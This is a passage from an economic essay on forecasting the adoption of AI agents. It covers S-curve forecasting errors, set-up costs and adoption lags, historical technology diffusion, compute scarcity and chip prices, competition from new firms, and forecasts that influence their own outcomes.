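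Ge and colleagues also tried a version that multiplied one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's original trend, which had a doubling time of about seven months, until July 2026 and then flattened. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, so this forecast was also too low. Ge and colleagues had said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than to make a rigorous one. They had also warned about the extra parameters, and the result supports that warning.

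*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) finds that this kind of error is common. Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to put the turning point close to the present, as people did for decades with world oil production, because it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. The same is true of agent adoption. Some families of S-curves are identical until they reach half their ceilings, so forecasters couldn't tell them apart even with perfect early data. The first users of a technology may also behave differently from everyone else, in which case forecasters can learn nothing about the majority from their adoption.

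A forecaster who estimates the ceiling from costs can instead update it each year and model adoption as moving toward the new ceiling. Suppose 5% of invoices go to agents today, agents would save money on 20%, and firms close 30% of the gap each year. With a fixed ceiling, adoption reaches 17% after five years. If the ceiling rises by ten percentage points a year, adoption reaches 40%. This method needs only one adoption rate and a series of cost estimates, and a forecaster can check each of them separately.

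### Agents that install other agents

An agent can help install other agents, whereas a robot couldn't rewire the factory for the next robot. It can write the software that connects a new agent to a firm's accounts, test that software on old invoices and draft the new procedures. This would reduce the set-up cost and the adoption lag in the model.

General-purpose agents could greatly reduce set-up costs, which would benefit small firms most. In the earlier worked example, an agent saved $137 per use and took 366 uses to repay a set-up cost of $50,000. If agents did enough of the installation to cut that cost to $10,000, repaying it would take 73 uses.

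The lag would shrink less, because much of it is spent on trials and waiting. Suppose a firm takes 36 months from cost parity to deployment. It spends 12 months on software and procedures, 9 running the agent alongside its clerks, and 15 waiting for an old contract to end and for managers to approve the change. If agents do the first part ten times faster, the lag falls to about 25 months, and even if they do it instantly, 24 months remain. Testing on past invoices could replace some of the parallel running, but it can't show how suppliers will respond to the agent's queries.

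Agents could also supervise other agents, which would lower the cost of review. In the same worked example, human review made up $50 of the $103 cost per accepted result. If a second agent reviewed the work for $5 and caught as many errors as the person did, the total would fall to $58. If it missed twice as many, perhaps because both agents make the same mistakes, the total would be $98 when an error costs $2,000. When an error costs $20,000, the total would be $818, compared with $463 under human review. Automatic supervision could therefore bring routine work to parity much sooner without speeding up parity for roles where errors are expensive.

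A forecaster should divide the lag into stages and shorten only the ones agents can speed up. Legal prohibitions, for example, stay in place no matter how quickly an agent can install itself.

### How long earlier general-purpose technologies took

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it has uses throughout the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Electricity and computers are the usual examples, and both spread more slowly than their advantages would suggest.

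Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors supplied about a tenth of the power in American factories in 1904, and more than half by 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to them. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread out on a single floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work, but owners had little reason to rebuild a factory that still made money. In a 1990 essay, Paul David argued that this slow reorganisation explained much of the delay in productivity growth.

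A firm that gives a clerk's existing tasks to an agent is like a factory owner who replaces the steam engine but leaves the rest of the factory unchanged. The cost formula covers the savings on those tasks, but the largest savings may come from redesigning the whole process, which has a different set-up cost. The forecaster then needs two parity dates, one for direct replacement and one for the redesign.

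Redesign also makes productivity figures misleading. Suppose a firm's 100 employees handle 1,000 claims a day, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign the process. Output falls to 900 claims a day, so measured productivity drops 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. When the new process is ready, all 100 employees return to claims and handle 1,300 a day. Measured productivity rises 44%, but it is only 30% higher than before the redesign began.

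Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the *productivity J-curve*. Barr cites their estimate that, counting this kind of hidden investment, American productivity was 15.9% higher in 2017 than official figures showed. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that firms aren't deploying agents, but they are no evidence of deployment either, because the early figures look the same when a project fails.

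Newer technologies have generally spread faster. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This lag was about 4.3 years shorter with each later decade of invention.

Comin and Hobijn's finding that adoption lags shrank by 4.3 years per decade supports a shorter lag for agents than for electric motors, but we can't use it to estimate how long that lag will be. The trend can't continue in a straight line, because a 45-year lag would vanish in about a century. They also measured the lag from invention to a country's first adoption, which includes the years before the technology was worth buying, whereas the lag in a cost-parity model begins at parity. Their measure also leaves out how much a country uses a technology after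 first adopting it, which can be very little.

Generative AI has spread at work much faster than computers did, counting from either of two starting points. In 1984, 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% used generative AI for their jobs. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which they date to 1977 for personal computers and to GPT-2 in 2019 for generative AI, so both figures come after about seven years. Both also come about three years after better-known launches, the IBM PC and ChatGPT. But the internet reached 42% only six years after it opened to business, so AI's speed isn't unprecedented. All these figures measure people's use of a tool, which doesn't require the reorganisation that agents may need.

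### When computation is scarce

If agents could do most office work for a few dollars an hour, firms would want far more computation than the world's chips can supply. The price of computation, which forecasts usually assume will keep falling, would then rise, affecting the first term in the cost formula.

Suppose agents could do 10 million hours of a country's work each week. The people who do that work now earn wages spread evenly between $20 and $100 an hour. An agent needs one hour on a chip for each hour of human work, plus 15 minutes of review by the person it replaces. A firm will therefore pay up to three quarters of the wage for an hour of chip time. Running a chip costs its owner $3 an hour.

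| Chip-hours available per week | Price per chip-hour | Agents do work that pays more than | Share of work done by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $63 | $84 an hour | 20% |
| 5 million | $45 | $60 an hour | 50% |
| 9 million | $21 | $28 an hour | 90% |
| 12 million | $3 | All of it | 100% |

With 2 million chip-hours available, firms bid the price of a chip-hour up to $63. An agent doing $84-an-hour work then costs $63 for the chip and $21 for review, the same as the person. Everyone who earns less than $84 an hour keeps their job, even though an agent could do the work on a chip that costs $3 an hour to run. A forecaster who used the $3 running cost instead of the $63 market price would predict that agents take over all the work.

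Better software makes each task cheaper, but it can make chips more expensive. If an agent needs only half an hour of chip time for each hour of work, the same 2 million chip-hours do 40% of the work. The cost of computation for an hour of work falls from $63 to $51, but a chip-hour now does two hours of work, so its price rises from $63 to $102.

Similarly, chip rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell. *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (东方财富网, 2026) says Nvidia reported on its November earnings call that customers were renewing leases on its old Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, while the price of each call to a model kept falling. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% in October. Token prices on Ramp fell 21% that month.

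Other evidence is less consistent with a shortage. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in one week in late November, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the newer B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85. Price levels are also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for the older H100 in mid-October, 29% above what customers in one index paid.

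These hourly prices aren't comparable with wages, because one chip can serve many users at once and a large model needs many chips. The cost ratio is a better guide. If an engineer earns $120 an hour and the ratio is 3%, a 21% price increase would raise the cost of computation for an hour of the engineer's work from $3.60 to $4.36. If review takes a quarter of the engineer's time, that cost would have to rise 25-fold, to $90, before the agent lost its cost advantage. In 2026, computation was not nearly scarce enough to raise the price of this kind of work to the human wage. One reason may be that most firms hadn't yet deployed agents widely enough to need much computation.

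High prices also lead companies to build more data centres, although power connections and chip factories take years to complete. In Esposito and Zhang's simulation, AI raises consumption by 5.7% after 15 years if the supply of computation responds weakly to price, and by 8.0% if it responds strongly.

A forecaster can account for limited chip supply by replacing the falling price trend with a supply curve and estimating how much work the available chips could do. The forecast for one occupation then depends on demand from all the others, because employers of invoice clerks have to outbid law firms for the same chips.

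### Firms that never adopt

Adoption curves usually measure the share of existing firms that use a technology. But a technology can also take over an industry if new firms use it to win customers from existing firms that never adopt it. Waymo, for example, built its own ride service instead of selling driverless cars to taxi companies. A survey of taxi companies would therefore have found almost no adoption in cities where passengers were taking hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week.

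Suppose 20% of an industry's existing firms deploy agents over ten years, while new firms built around agents take 30% of its sales. If the existing firms are all the same size, firms using agents then make 44% of sales. A forecaster who surveyed only the original firms would report 20%. New firms also have a much shorter adoption lag, because they have no old software contracts to wait out and no staff to reassign.

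New firms mattered a great deal as computers spread. Esposito and Zhang found that American firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. But new firms replace old ones all the time, and many of these were restaurants and shops that owed little to computers.

Comparing industries gives a better test. By 1982, older firms in an industry one standard deviation more exposed to automation patents had lost about five percentage points more employment, measured as a share of the industry's 1978 total. By 1998 the gap had grown to nine points and new firms had offset about six of them, but the margins of error were larger than the estimates.

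There are early signs of the same process with AI. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI can do more of a founder's work or of the industry's own tasks. But up to early 2026, the more exposed industries had created no more jobs at new workplaces than other industries. In their model, this is normal at first, because the number of finished products initially grows with the square of time after a burst of new projects. A forecaster who checked after one year would therefore see very few finished products, only a quarter as many as after two years.

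Barr proposes a score for the risk firms take by waiting to adopt AI. The score rises the further a firm is from what AI would allow and the faster its competitors adopt, and it falls if the firm has advantages such as loyal customers or valuable data. A score of 5 is meant to represent a 5% chance each year of losing market share or profit margin to competitors, but Barr chose the scale to give that percentage and has not yet tested it against actual losses.

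The cost formula still works for new firms, but the S-curve has to measure the share of output or working hours instead of the share of firms. The forecaster also needs a model of competition in each industry to predict how quickly new firms will win customers, which depends on brands, licences and funding as well as cost. Competition from new firms matters less in aviation and medicine, where they need the same approvals as established firms, unless they can afford years of testing, as Waymo could with driverless cars.

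### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts about AI can affect what they predict by changing investment, careers and laws. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that spend the most on AI often make the boldest predictions about it, so their forecasts and their spending reinforce each other. The more than $300 billion a year that large technology companies spend is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

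A forecast can speed up the deployment it predicts. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. If students had listened, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists and paid them more, so AI would have reached cost parity sooner. A forecast can also delay deployment. Airline unions are campaigning to keep two pilots in every cockpit partly because they expect manufacturers to try to remove one.

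For example, suppose investors expect agents to take over a job in 2040, but a cost-parity model gives 2036. For each year that a published forecast falls before 2040, investors build enough extra computing capacity to bring the actual date forward by six months. Publishing 2036 therefore moves the date to 2034. Publishing 2034 moves it to 2033, and repeating the correction eventually gives 2032, where the published and actual dates match. If the forecast instead alarmed regulators, and they added six months of delay for each year, publishing 2036 would move the date to 2038, and the repeated corrections would settle at about 2037.

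The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, a public forecast can still come true if the forecaster knows how people will react to it. Nobody knows whether investors or regulators will react more strongly to a forecast about AI, so the forecaster can't work out a date that accounts for both reactions.

No change to the cost formula or the S-curve fixes this. Sarma and colleagues recommend *conditional forecasts*, which say what would happen under each of several policies or levels of investment. For airline pilots, a forecaster could give one range of dates if regulators keep the two-pilot rule and another if they relax it, without predicting which they will choose. This is also more useful to regulators because they can see how much the rule affects the timing, which a single date can't show. A conditional forecast can still influence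 their decision, but acting on it doesn't make it wrong, as long as the forecast covers the option they choose.
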